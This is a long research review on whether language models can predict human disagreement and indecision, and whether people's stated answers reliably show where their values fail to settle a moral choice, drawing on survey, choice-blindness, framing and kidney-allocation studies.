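Annotators are people who label or compare texts, often to produce training data. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied two collections of chatbot reply pairs, each pair compared by several annotators. Annotators disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of the pairs in one collection and 24% in the other. The researchers then tested whether reward models could identify the pairs on which annotators had strong opposing preferences.

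Ordinary reward models could not predict which pairs of responses people disagreed about. Ranking pairs by how close their two scores were gave an AUROC of only 0.40 to 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Models that return a range of scores reached 0.55 to 0.65. The lowest of these results came from the training method in the original work on distributional preference learning, and two newer methods did better. Even at 0.65, a model ranks a divisive pair above one people agreed on only about two times in three. Most of the disagreements concerned length, format or vague requests, so these results are weak evidence of whether models can predict disagreement on moral questions.

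Researchers can instead ask a language model to forecast disagreement. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) gave models the annotators' guidelines and asked what share of annotators would apply a label. The five data sets covered hate speech, three kinds of emotion, and preferences between chatbot replies. The researchers compared models trained on human ratings with models trained to reason at length on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming.

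On items where at least a third of annotators had dissented, the reasoning models did better than their counterparts in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons. Making them reason for longer rarely helped. But the models trained on human ratings improved in 70% of comparisons when the prompt asked them to reason step by step, so reasoning itself does not seem to be the problem. Ni and colleagues read a small sample of cases where a reasoning model and its counterpart gave different forecasts. In 85% of them, the reasoning model focused on the guidelines as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the other model took people's different backgrounds into account. Training on problems with one right answer may encourage models to treat the guidelines this way.

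All the models were rather inaccurate on the divisive items. The minority share on these items was always between one third and one half, so always guessing one half would give an error of at most 0.17. The language models' error, averaged over model sizes, was at least 0.19 for every data set, prompt and type of training. But always guessing one half cannot identify which items are divisive. On a random sample of items, the best correlation between predicted and actual variance ranged from 0.18 to 0.46, depending on the data set.

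These correlations probably understate the models' ability, because a handful of annotators is a noisy sample of a population. If the population is evenly divided about an item, four annotators will still all agree one time in eight, and a correct forecast of disagreement will then look like an error. But noise doesn't explain all of the models' errors, because small networks trained on thousands of human labels did better despite the same noise, both on hate speech in the random sample and on all the emotion data. The language models did better than the small networks on preferences between chatbot replies in the random sample.

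How the question is asked also matters. In 95% of Ni and colleagues' comparisons, asking for a percentage gave a better correlation than repeatedly sampling single answers. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compares stated percentages with the probabilities the model assigns to each option as its next word. The two can differ even about which answer is most likely, so developers need human data to decide which to use.

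### Forecasts about one person

An AI that acts for a particular owner needs to predict her reply, not the average reply of people like her. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models a real person's demographic details and asked them to predict that person's survey answers. They compared the models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among people with the same details. On questions about American social attitudes, the models at best tied with the table. On questions about values in 63 countries, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the strongest simple baseline.

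The models' simulated answers also depended far more on identity than real people's answers do. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. A model with this fault will tend to predict firm, opposite answers from conservatives and liberals where many real people on both sides hesitate or give the same answer. Larger models were no less prone to this. The four models tested included Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is much newer than any model in the SimBench tests.

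Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to prompts with demographic details, and richer information about a person seems to help. In the 2025 round of Learning With Disagreements, teams had to predict which label each annotator would choose. The winning team found that examples of an annotator's earlier judgements greatly improved its predictions, while demographic details made almost no difference. The three best systems predicted individual labels, then added them up to get a prediction for the group.

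This helped much more in some data sets than in others. In one, 506 annotators judged whether replies in online exchanges were ironic. The winner's error rate was 28.9%, compared with 31.6% for always choosing the most frequent label, and no other team significantly beat that baseline. In another data set, the same four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the best system cut the error rate from 34.5% to 12.4%. The best systems also used the annotators' written explanations of their labels. An AI facing a new dilemma will not have its owner's explanation of a choice she has yet to make. Leonardelli and colleagues add that every annotator in the test also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test how well systems predict the judgments of people they have no data on.

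People's inconsistency limits how accurate any such forecast can be. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot replies, then compared them again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. But if 68% is roughly right, a model that repeated each person's first answer would be wrong about a third of the time. A detector that treated changed answers as a sign of unsettled preferences would have to predict whether a person's answer will change, rather than what the answer will be.

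### Forecasts that someone cannot decide

There seems to be no published experiment in which a language model predicts that a particular person will be undecided and researchers then check that person's reply. The prediction argument needs such evidence to support its first premise.

One reason is that researchers often discard the relevant replies. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares language models with respondents to the European Social Survey on 47 questions about values. Respondents left about 3% of the questions unanswered on average, and the main analysis ignores these missing answers for simplicity. They most often left unanswered the questions about where they place themselves between left and right (14.9% gave no answer) and how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work (13.2%). At least one language model also refused to answer each of these,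 so the main analysis excludes both. Some of these respondents may have wanted privacy, but others may not have had an answer.

Studies of human indecision could supply the missing data. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), people choosing which patient should receive a kidney could flip a coin instead. They chose the coin flip much more often than language models did when the models answered for themselves. People chose it at fairly similar rates across scenarios, which suggests that a description of the scenario would help a forecaster little and that the forecaster would need information about the person. Statistical models of how undecided people behave already exist, for example in *Indecision Modeling* (2020), and could provide a baseline for judging a language model's predictions.

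When people have to choose, their explanations may still show that they were torn. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) looks for signs such as hedging, self-correction, arguing back and forth, and discomfort with the choice. One participant chose between two patients and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Researchers could ask a language model to predict which choices will produce such remarks, then score its predictions against the explanations people wrote.

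Forecasts of how a group will split might serve as a rough substitute for forecasts of individual indecision if people were most often undecided where groups are evenly divided. Some evidence for this comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the replies of two anonymous chatbots and may declare a tie. According to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), ties become more frequent as the contest between two chatbots gets closer, with a correlation of −0.575 between the tie rate and the margin of victory. However, the median tie rate among the closest contests was only 21%, so most people still picked a winner, and a tie may express indifference rather than indecision. The figures also describe pairs of chatbots over many conversations, not single questions.

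People are often undecided because they have reasons on both sides, and language models seem to handle this badly when they simulate survey respondents. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) had models first produce claims about what someone of a given sex or education would think. When these claims conflicted, the models failed to weigh them and arrive at the person's actual response. For half of the survey questions tested, the models produced claims that agreed with the question's statement whatever the person's background. A model might therefore predict that a dog owner with good reasons for and against the operation is simply in favour.

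A direct test would not be hard to run. Researchers could give people separate buttons for "cannot decide", "indifferent" and "want more information", and have a model predict which one each person will press. Accuracy would be a misleading measure, because if 10% of people are undecided, a model that never predicts indecision is right 90% of the time about whether someone is undecided. AUROC would avoid this problem, since that model would score only 0.5.

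### Cases that nobody has discussed

Most of the surveys in these experiments are public, so a model's training data may include reports of the results. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) tests GPT-4o mini on an American survey from 2022. The model's training data extend to October 2023, and the researchers acknowledge that the data may include summaries of the survey's results. A detector would need to work on cases such as mirrored dogs and brain-tissue teddy bears, for which no survey results exist.

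One way to check whether a model is recalling survey results is to compare its accuracy on surveys from before and after its training ended. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) does this with several years of a survey of computer-security professionals. The models' answers matched people's poorly in every year, with no systematic difference between surveys from before and after training ended. Because there was little accuracy to lose, the lack of a drop is weak evidence against recall.

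Models have less trouble with new questions on a familiar subject. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained models to match the distribution of human survey answers and found that they could also predict answers to unseen questions in the same domain. Their success on other topics depended on how closely those topics were related to the original one, as politics is to trust in institutions. The models may be relying partly on similar wording. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) compares three language models with two simple methods that predict a new answer from the answers to similarly worded questions. The language models generally did better, but on one survey all the methods did worse, and the simple methods matched the language models when only about 20% of the human answers were available.

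Similar wording is a poor guide when a small change of words alters the moral question. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 short moral scenarios from a set on which Dillion and colleagues (2023) had found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings and people's. They changed a few words in each and collected new ratings from people and from several models. Here are four of the results for GPT-4o-mini, where negative ratings mean that the act is immoral:

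| Original act, and the changed version | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts off an elder's beard to shame him; to shave him | −2.94; +0.48 | −3.90; −3.82 |
| Shuts the lift door on an elderly neighbour; on an elderly mosquito | −2.36; +1.22 | −3.47; −3.28 |
| Stops his wife leaving home; leaving Earth | −3.00; −0.06 | −3.98; −3.67 |
| Copies a classmate's exam answers; notes about the exam | −2.24; −1.27 | −3.80; −2.37 |

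In the first three cases, people's ratings changed considerably and the model's hardly changed. In the fourth, the most ordinary, the model's rating changed more than people's did. In all four, people disagreed more about the unfamiliar version. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2025, and a current one would probably account for the mosquito. GPT-4o-mini also rated the acts in the role of a participant, and asking it directly to forecast the spread of ratings might have worked better. However, Schröder and colleagues also found notable discrepancies between people and Centaur, a larger model trained on about 10 million human responses from psychological experiments.

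The blogger dynomight wrote twelve moral puzzles, ranging from the familiar to the very strange, that come closest to the kind of case that matters here. An ordinary one is about killing male chicks on egg farms. In one of the strangest, an AI learns that the only conscious being in the universe is a man called Bob in Ohio, and decides not to tell him. Eight language models and 1,547 readers estimated what percentage of Western adults would agree with a given verdict on each puzzle. The models' estimates were fairly close to the readers' average, but the answers became more scattered as the puzzles became stranger.

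Nobody polled Western adults on the puzzles, so the models and the readers could have made the same mistakes. The question was also only about how many people would agree. If a model estimates that 30% would approve of keeping the news from Bob, the estimate doesn't show how many of the other 70% think it's wrong and how many don't know what to think.

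## Is what people say a reliable sign that their values run out?

Even if a model correctly predicted every reply to dynomight's puzzles, those replies would still have to be a good guide to people's values. The second premise of the prediction argument is that they are. It says that a person's values settle a case when she answers firmly and don't when she says "I can't say". But a person may answer firmly although her values favour neither option, and a detector that relies on her answer will then miss an underdefined situation. She may also say that she can't decide when more time, a missing fact or a better question would have settled the matter, which leads to a false alarm.

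### Opinions about laws that do not exist

In 1980, George Bishop and colleagues reported that about a third of respondents gave an opinion on an imaginary "Public Affairs Act". When interviewers first offered the option of having no opinion, only about one in ten gave an opinion. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, found that a significant minority of the British public would also evaluate policies that did not exist. Best and McDermott, in *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions*, looked for the same problem with a real law, the USA Patriot Act, and warn that pollsters may create opinions while measuring them.

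These answers are weak evidence of gaps in people's values. Someone who hears "Public Affairs Act" may guess what such a law would do, and her values may well determine her opinion of that imagined law. But the studies show that many people answer just because someone has asked, and that about two thirds of them stop answering if they have an easy way to decline.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains reward models on comparisons that often give annotators no way to say that they have no preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many annotators therefore record preferences they do not have. In one data set, an annotator rated the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by a polite offer of help, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 points out of 100.

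### Defending the opposite of one's own answer

*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested moral opinions, which people presumably care about more than fictitious laws or polite greetings. The researchers gave 160 passers-by in a park a questionnaire on a clipboard. About half rated their agreement, from 1 (complete disagreement) to 9 (complete agreement), with general moral principles, and the others with statements about issues then in the Swedish news. The participants then turned back to the first page, read some of their answers aloud and explained them.

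Meanwhile, a slip of paper carrying the original statements had stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing a new set underneath. Two of the statements that participants now read aloud were the reverse of those they had rated. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now saw the same high rating beside a statement that governments should be permitted to monitor it. The experimenter summed up the reversed position by asking "so you do agree that…?" and then asked for reasons.

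Participants corrected a reversed answer, or said afterwards that it had seemed wrong, in only 47% of cases, and 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal. Three raters who did not know the original answers then judged transcripts of the explanations and agreed that 53% of participants had argued clearly for the opposite of their own view at least once.

Participants could mark 5 for neutral or undecided, and they did so for 36 of the 320 statements (11%) that the experimenters reversed. Hall and colleagues excluded those. Participants missed more than half of the other reversals, although these moved their positions by an average of 4.4 points. They were more likely to notice a reversal when their original rating was strong, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of answers at the ends of the scale. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing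 reversals than anyone else.

Hall and colleagues hesitate to conclude that these attitudes were not real, because that would mean half the Swedish population had no articulated view on the most visible moral issues of the day. But the premise is undermined even by the more modest conclusion that many people could find convincing reasons for either side within a few minutes, and that their ratings barely showed this. Some may have trusted what was on the paper more than their memory, and they might still have reached a firm view if they had considered both sides together.

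Similar results from annotators are harder to interpret. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two chatbot replies and then justified their choices. On four trials each, the justification page showed the rejected reply as if they had chosen it, and they failed to object 91% of the time. They were judging unfamiliar text and could no longer see both replies, so many may have forgotten which one they chose. Some justifications matched the original choice, which suggests a few people remembered it without noticing the swap.

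An AI could not use such tricks as a routine check, even if its users allowed it to deceive them, because the tricks can change the values they are meant to test. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) report in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people may like an option more within seconds of someone swapping it for the one they chose. Hall and colleagues suspect that some of their participants might have kept the reversed opinions if no one had explained the trick at the end.

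### Order and wording among philosophers

Practice in moral reasoning may not make people's answers more reliable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of moral scenarios influenced professional philosophers about as much as it influenced the comparison groups. In a later experiment, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they tried to eliminate the effect, recruiting 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

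In one scenario, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In another, someone can save the five only by pushing a hiker into its path (or, for half the participants, by dropping a person through a trapdoor). Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The average rating for diverting the boxcar was 3.2, on the good side of the scale, when participants saw it first, and 4.2, on the bad side, when they saw it second. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated both acts the same when they saw the diversion first, and 56% did when they saw it second.

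Wording had an even larger effect. In one problem, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities adopt one of two programmes. The first will save 200 people, and the second has a 1 in 4 chance of saving everyone and a 3 in 4 chance of saving no one. Across this problem and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options gave the number of people who would be saved, and 79% chose it when the options gave the number who would die. If the two groups were alike, at least 47% of philosophers would have chosen differently had they read the other version.

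Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took nearly twice as long as the others, but the order and wording of the cases influenced them just as much. Philosophers who said they had held a stable opinion beforehand, or who claimed expertise on these very problems, were no less susceptible. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, reports that later work has confirmed the findings on order.

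People's views on general principles may be more stable than their verdicts on cases. In the 2012 study, the order of the scenarios influenced whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, the view that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect. But in the later experiment, the order made no detectable difference. The doctrine was endorsed by 59% after one order and 62% after the other.

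Some of the wording effect could be harmless. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so anyone who cares only about the average number saved would be indifferent between them, and the wording could decide their choice without leading them to an option they consider worse. Researchers could check this by raising the number of people certain to be saved from 200 to 210. Indifference between options does not explain the boxcar ratings, because participants rated each act separately.

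If shown both versions of the disease problem, most of these philosophers would presumably agree that their answers should match. Their values include that requirement, but it does not determine which answer should change. Each philosopher could be confident about the version they read and still have no settled view on the choice.

### Preferences made for the occasion

These results make sense if people often have no ready-made preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues trace this idea through several decades of psychology. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described preference reversals, in which people choose A over B but rate B higher on a numerical scale. Slovic later argued that people construct preferences when asked for them, from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. The political scientist John Zaller similarly proposed that people hold many considerations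 about an issue and base their answers on a sample of them.

A simple model shows how this could produce both kinds of error. Suppose two women each have ten considerations about a choice between A and B, and each answers after thinking of two at random. She names an option if both favour it, and says she cannot decide if they conflict. With all ten in mind, the first woman would choose A and the second would still be unable to choose.

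| Her ten considerations | Says "A" | Says "B" | Says she cannot decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 favour A, 3 favour B | 47% | 7% | 47% |
| 5 favour A, 5 favour B | 22% | 22% | 56% |

If the two kinds of people were equally common, about 46% of those who said they could not decide would have values that settled the choice, and about 45% of those who answered firmly would have values that did not settle it. These numbers are invented, and real considerations differ in weight, but in a population like this one a detector could learn very little from a single reply.

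The model still gives each woman a fixed list, and so a fixed defined range. On a stronger version of the view, the question also determines which considerations exist and how much each one weighs. A person's values would then settle a case only for a given way of asking about it. One could still define the range as the situations in which every reasonable way of asking leads to the same answer, though that range would shrink as people thought of more ways to ask. Many ordinary cases would remain inside it. For example, no fair question is likely to persuade a carer to leave residents in a burning care home.

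Ghafouri and colleagues do not argue for the stronger version. They treat constructed preferences as somewhat informative and expect people to have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better than another.

### When people wrongly say they cannot decide

People say "I can't decide" for several reasons besides unsettled values. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, points out that they may lack information, or may find it too painful to do what they know is best, such as cutting off an arm to save their life. A badly chosen question can also leave someone without an answer. A daughter who cannot say whether doctors should resuscitate her father may answer at once if they ask instead what he would have wanted.

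Giving up on such questions too early is a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a snake's tail, which may seem to have no definite beginning until one traces down from the rib cage and finds it. An AI that treated every "I can't decide" as a sign of unsettled values would abandon many questions that had answers. None of the experiments above measured how often this would happen, because none checked whether undecided people later found an answer.

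Moral dumbfounding might look like evidence that people's values run out. In the best-known example, Jonathan Haidt told people about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who make love once while on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. *Stranger than Fiction* reports that most people call this wrong but struggle to explain why. Whenever they mentioned a harm, such as the risk to a child, the experimenter pointed out that the story had ruled it out, continuing until they had no more reasons to offer. According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, the original experiment also used a glass of juice into which someone had dipped a sterilised cockroach, and a story about cannibalism.

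Dumbfounded people have a verdict but cannot justify it. If a detector treated the missing justification as a sign of unsettled values, it might raise a false alarm. That depends on how one interprets the experiment, and psychologists disagree about how to interpret it.

Haidt concluded that intuition produces the verdict, perhaps without any reasoning behind it. If so, the intuition may be the relevant value, and it settles the matter. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* reports doubts about whether people regard the incest as harmless at all. If they silently expect Julie and Mark to suffer, they have judged a harmful act, and their verdict doesn't show what they think of the harmless one in the story. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* offers a third explanation. People rarely discuss taboos, so they learn that incest is wrong without learning why, and their verdict is very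 stable even though they can say little to justify it. As an example of this silence, *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that a Scottish parliamentary committee took less than a minute, without debate, to reject a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults.

Researchers could separate some of these explanations by asking people what they think would happen to Julie and Mark. If people who believed no harm would follow still called the act wrong, hidden harm would not explain their judgment. A detector needs the same information, because people who don't believe the story as described are judging a different situation.

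### Options that are on a par

Some people who say they cannot decide are right. In Chang's example, a diner tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie and finds neither tastier. A dollop of cream improves the pie, but she still finds neither dessert tastier, so by the small-improvement test the original two are not equally tasty to her.

Chang argues that the two desserts are on a par, while many philosophers would call them incomparable. She proposes parity as a fourth way for things to compare, in addition to better, worse and equally good. Two options are on a par when there is a real difference in value between them that favours neither. Their overall value is typically similar, like that of two essays with the same grade, but they are good in very different ways. Chang rejects the explanation that the diner is ignorant, because the diner has authority over how things taste to her. She also denies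 that the difficulty comes from tastiness having no unit of measurement. A lifetime achievement plainly adds more to a person's well-being than a slice of pie, even though nobody can measure both contributions in one unit.

| How the options compare | Does the difference favour one of them? | Size of the difference | Fitting response, according to Chang |
|---|---|---|---|
| One is better | Yes | More than zero | Choose the better one |
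| Equally good | No | Zero | Pick either, for instance by flipping a coin |
| On a par | No | More than zero | Commit to one, or drift into one |
| Incomparable | There is no difference in value to assess | None | Select one without being guided by reasons |

Committing, in Chang's sense, means putting oneself behind some feature of an option, which creates a new reason to choose it. Someone torn between philosophy and law may commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, and may then have more reason to become a philosopher than a lawyer. She could also drift into law because it is safe or will please her parents, without putting herself behind either consideration. Chang considers drifting rational too, but it doesn't give her a new reason.

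On this account, a person who says "I can't decide" today and "philosophy" next week may be right both times. Today her values do not settle the choice, so the situation is underdefined. By next week they do, because she has added to them. A model might correctly predict that she will commit to philosophy, but if an AI enrolled her in philosophy because of that prediction, it would be acting on a reason she had not yet created. A record of people's choices would not help either, since it would look the same for someone who drifted into law and someone who committed to it.

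The account is controversial. Joseph Raz holds that people can choose rationally between incomparable options, for example because they want one of them. Chang replies that this counts the want twice if it already mattered to the comparison, and changes the subject if it didn't. Other philosophers, including John Broome, think that in a hard choice it is indeterminate which option is better. Chang objects that settling the matter arbitrarily would then always be rational, which leaves out what makes the choice hard. A detector should flag the choice on any of these views. The views differ more about what the AI may do next. An arbitrary choice might be acceptable if the matter is indeterminate, but if the options are on a par, the person loses the chance to commit when the AI chooses for her.

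### Where the defined range ends

Even if people's replies were accurate, they might not reveal an exact boundary. A man who is 1.8 metres tall is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy no amount of measurement will settle the question. It is also unclear at what height these borderline cases begin. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, meaning that the term "borderline case" has borderline cases of its own. Some have argued that the idea is incoherent or illusory. Bobzien (2013) replies in *Higher-Order Vagueness and Borderline Nestings* that these critics confuse it with a different kind of borderline case.

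"Well defined" seems to be vague in the same way as "tall". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* represents "tall" by a curve that rises gradually around 180 cm instead of jumping at a fixed height. The woman torn between nursing and the cello could have a similar curve. Suppose the salary above which she prefers nursing is normally distributed across days, with a mean of $90,000 and a standard deviation of $5,000. She would then prefer nursing on about 98% of days at $100,000 and on about 2% at $80,000.

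Developers who want to draw a line must choose the percentage of days on which she must prefer nursing for her values to count as settled. At 95%, the line falls at about $98,200, and at 99%, it falls at about $101,600. More data about her would make the curve more precise, but neither the curve nor her values determine which percentage to use.

This rules out an exact detector, but a detector can still be useful. At $150,000 her preference is clear on any sensible standard, and at $70,000 she clearly has none. A detector that is right about such cases can flag everything in between. It will raise some false alarms but rarely miss an underdefined choice.

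### Stable answers and considered answers

Since a single reply can mislead, a detector might rely only on answers that stay the same across occasions, wordings and orders. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend such checks for training data. In one data set, annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. When two prompts meant the same thing, the same annotator's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the same request in different words.

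This annotator probably misread the question rather than lacking a settled view on sabotaging reactors, so an unstable answer can come from well inside the range where values are defined. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks. That is a good reason to think that carelessness does not explain all of the inconsistency, though it may still explain the reactor ratings.

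A stable answer can also mislead. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be consistent but will answer a different question from the one the developers had in mind. A developer who selects annotators for consistency is also partly choosing whose values the AI learns. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half did, and leaving out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts.

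In the model with ten considerations, asking twice reduces misses but increases false alarms. Suppose the detector treats a choice as settled only if a woman names the same option both times, and that she thinks of a fresh pair of considerations each time. The woman whose considerations are evenly divided would pass by luck 10% of the time, down from 44% when asked once. But the woman who would choose A on full consideration would fail 78% of the time, up from 47%.

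Reflection could reduce both errors, because someone who brings all ten considerations to mind no longer depends on which two came first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results show that an extra minute or so isn't enough, at least for these dilemmas, but they don't show what a month would do. Over a month, a person may also persuade herself of something new. Hall and colleagues' participants unknowingly used their skill at argument on themselves, and Wu cites research in which secretly reversing people's stated political attitudes later shifted their voting intentions.

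A considered answer is therefore better evidence if different routes lead to it, for example if the owner of the dying dog would decide the same way whether she spoke to her vet or her sister first. Researchers can compare groups of people who took different routes, as they do in experiments on order. But each owner can take only one route, so nobody can check what she would have decided if she had taken the other.

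## Do language models hesitate where people hesitate?

The third premise of the prediction argument is that the model will act on its prediction. It might not, since a model could correctly predict that people would be unable to choose and still pick an option when a user asked it to decide. Experiments on models' own answers come closest to testing this premise. They also help show whether models hesitate in the same cases as people. If they did, a developer could treat a model's hesitation as a warning that the situation lies outside the range where its values are well defined, without having the model predict how people would reply.

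### One kidney and two patients

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, people and nine language models from 2024 and 2025 chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The instructions said that a patient who did not receive it was likely to die within a year. Each description gave the patient's age, daily alcoholic drinks before diagnosis, and number of dependent children. In one case, both patients are 32 and do not drink, but patient A has one child and patient B has two. The patients differed in only one of these facts in nine of the 14 cases, and in at least two in the other five.

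When people had to name a patient, 17% of their choices went against the majority. The researchers gave each model the 14 cases 60 times, and eight of the models departed from their own usual choice in only 0.2% to 6.2% of answers.

The researchers then added the option "Flip a coin". Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models did, but much less often than people did. To test whether the models avoided this option because of its wording, they replaced it with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". The wording affected how often Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the added option, but models rarely chose it under any wording.

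Choosing a coin flip doesn't always mean that someone has no answer. They may find the patients exactly equal, or have a view but not want to be responsible for a death. So the gap between people and models shows that the models commit to an answer more readily, but it doesn't show how many of the 14 cases are underdefined.

Further training changed this behaviour easily. The researchers trained four smaller open models on the choices of 132 people, who had each made 40 such decisions with the coin available. They used each person's first 30 decisions for training and the last 10 for testing. None of the four models had chosen the coin before this training, but they chose it often afterwards. The best model predicted 66% of the decisions, up from 45%. A small neural network trained only on these data did about as well.

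But the models mostly flipped the coin in different cases than people did. More than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they didn't flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had. A model's coin flip would therefore correctly signal human indecision less than 40% of the time. Whether that is better than chance depends on how often people flipped the coin. If they did so in 30% of cases, random signals would be correct 30% of the time.

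The training examples partly explain this, because they described the patients but not the person deciding. The researchers also showed each model 20 of a person's earlier decisions and asked it to answer the next 20 as that person would. No model got more than 55% right, while a small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions got 76%. Those decisions therefore contained useful information about the person that the language models did not use.

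### Rules that never run out

Another experiment in the same study suggests that models hesitate so little because they let one trait override the others. It used eight kinds of patient, who were aged 30 or 70, drank once a month or five times a day, and were either healthy or had skin cancer in remission. The researchers put all 28 possible pairs to 289 people, and 30 times to each model. People generally favored younger patients over lighter drinkers, but made exceptions when the younger patient both drank heavily and had had cancer. DeepSeek's two models ranked every younger patient above every older one, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 ranked every light drinker above every heavy drinker.

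This is a lexicographic ordering, which compares two options on the most important attribute and moves to the next only if they tie, the way a dictionary sorts words. Such a rule gives an answer for every pair of patients who differ in any respect, so a model that follows it has no reason to choose the coin. By contrast, someone who weighs age against health and drinking can find the reasons on each side about equally strong, or not know how to compare them.

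A model can rank patients strictly without having settled on a ranking. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking habits before age when the conversation included their earlier answers, but put age first when each pair came in a fresh conversation. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose firmly in the original 14 cases, yet it changed its preferred patient in five of them when the researchers described patient B before patient A and changed nothing else. If a person did this, as respondents did in the 1950 survey about journalists, we would have reason to doubt that their values settled the choice.

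The models also stayed decisive where people were most divided. The researchers tested them on cases that an earlier study had chosen because people disagreed about them, such as the choice between a patient with a criminal record and children and a patient with neither. When one patient was better in every respect, models and people nearly always agreed. But in several of the divisive cases, most models consistently preferred the patient whom most people had rejected.

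### When stated preferences leave the answer open

Researchers can disagree about whether a model should hesitate over a moral dilemma. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, avoid this problem by using questions where logic determines whether an answer exists. They gave four models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model gpt-oss-120b) a list of someone's preferences, then asked a question that the list either settled or left open.

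One version of their test describes a person choosing a meal. The person likes pizza the most, then sushi, and so on down a long list of dishes. The model has to say which of two bundles this person prefers: sushi and tiramisu, or burgers and jambalaya. Suppose the list puts sushi above burgers, burgers above jambalaya, and jambalaya above tiramisu. Here are two ways of scoring the dishes that both fit this order:

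| | Sushi | Burgers | Jambalaya | Tiramisu | Sushi and tiramisu | Burgers and jambalaya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scoring | 10 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Second scoring | 10 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 7 |

The scorings favour different bundles, so the list doesn't determine which bundle is better, and the right reply is "Can't decide". The list would be enough to choose sushi with burgers over jambalaya with tiramisu, because each dish in the first bundle can be paired with a worse one in the second.

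Hosseini and colleagues tested four models on three kinds of list. When the list determined the choice, the models scored 100% in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and list type, and 85% in the other. When the list left the choice open, they answered that it was open in 0% to 20% of their replies and picked the bundle with the best single item in at least 80%. This is again a lexicographic rule, and it gave strange results when the bundles differed in size. All four models always chose one highly ranked item over a bundle of lower-ranked ones, even when the bundle held more than 20.

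Between 70% and 100% of the replies to open questions applied such a rule without mentioning it, so a user would rarely find out. Counting a reply as correct if it named its assumption raised the models' scores by no more than 17 percentage points. Even in the familiar setting of meals, where GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b each answered 60 open questions, only one of their 120 replies was right.

The models also filled gaps in other ways. When a question concerned items missing from the list, Gemini sometimes added them at the end in alphabetical order. Claude often compared two items by counting how many others each was known to beat. Both methods produce a definite answer that doesn't follow from what the person said.

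The diner may know which meal she wants, but the list has too little information to settle the question, so this is a case of inductive ambiguity and not an underdefined situation. An assistant ordering her dinner could ask her. A model that applies its own rule without asking would never learn if she had no answer.

### What an "uncertain" option changes

The models may have answered only out of convention, since users usually want an answer, so Hosseini and colleagues varied how clearly the prompt allowed the model to decline. The results depended on whether the model could do the reasoning needed to tell settled questions from open ones.

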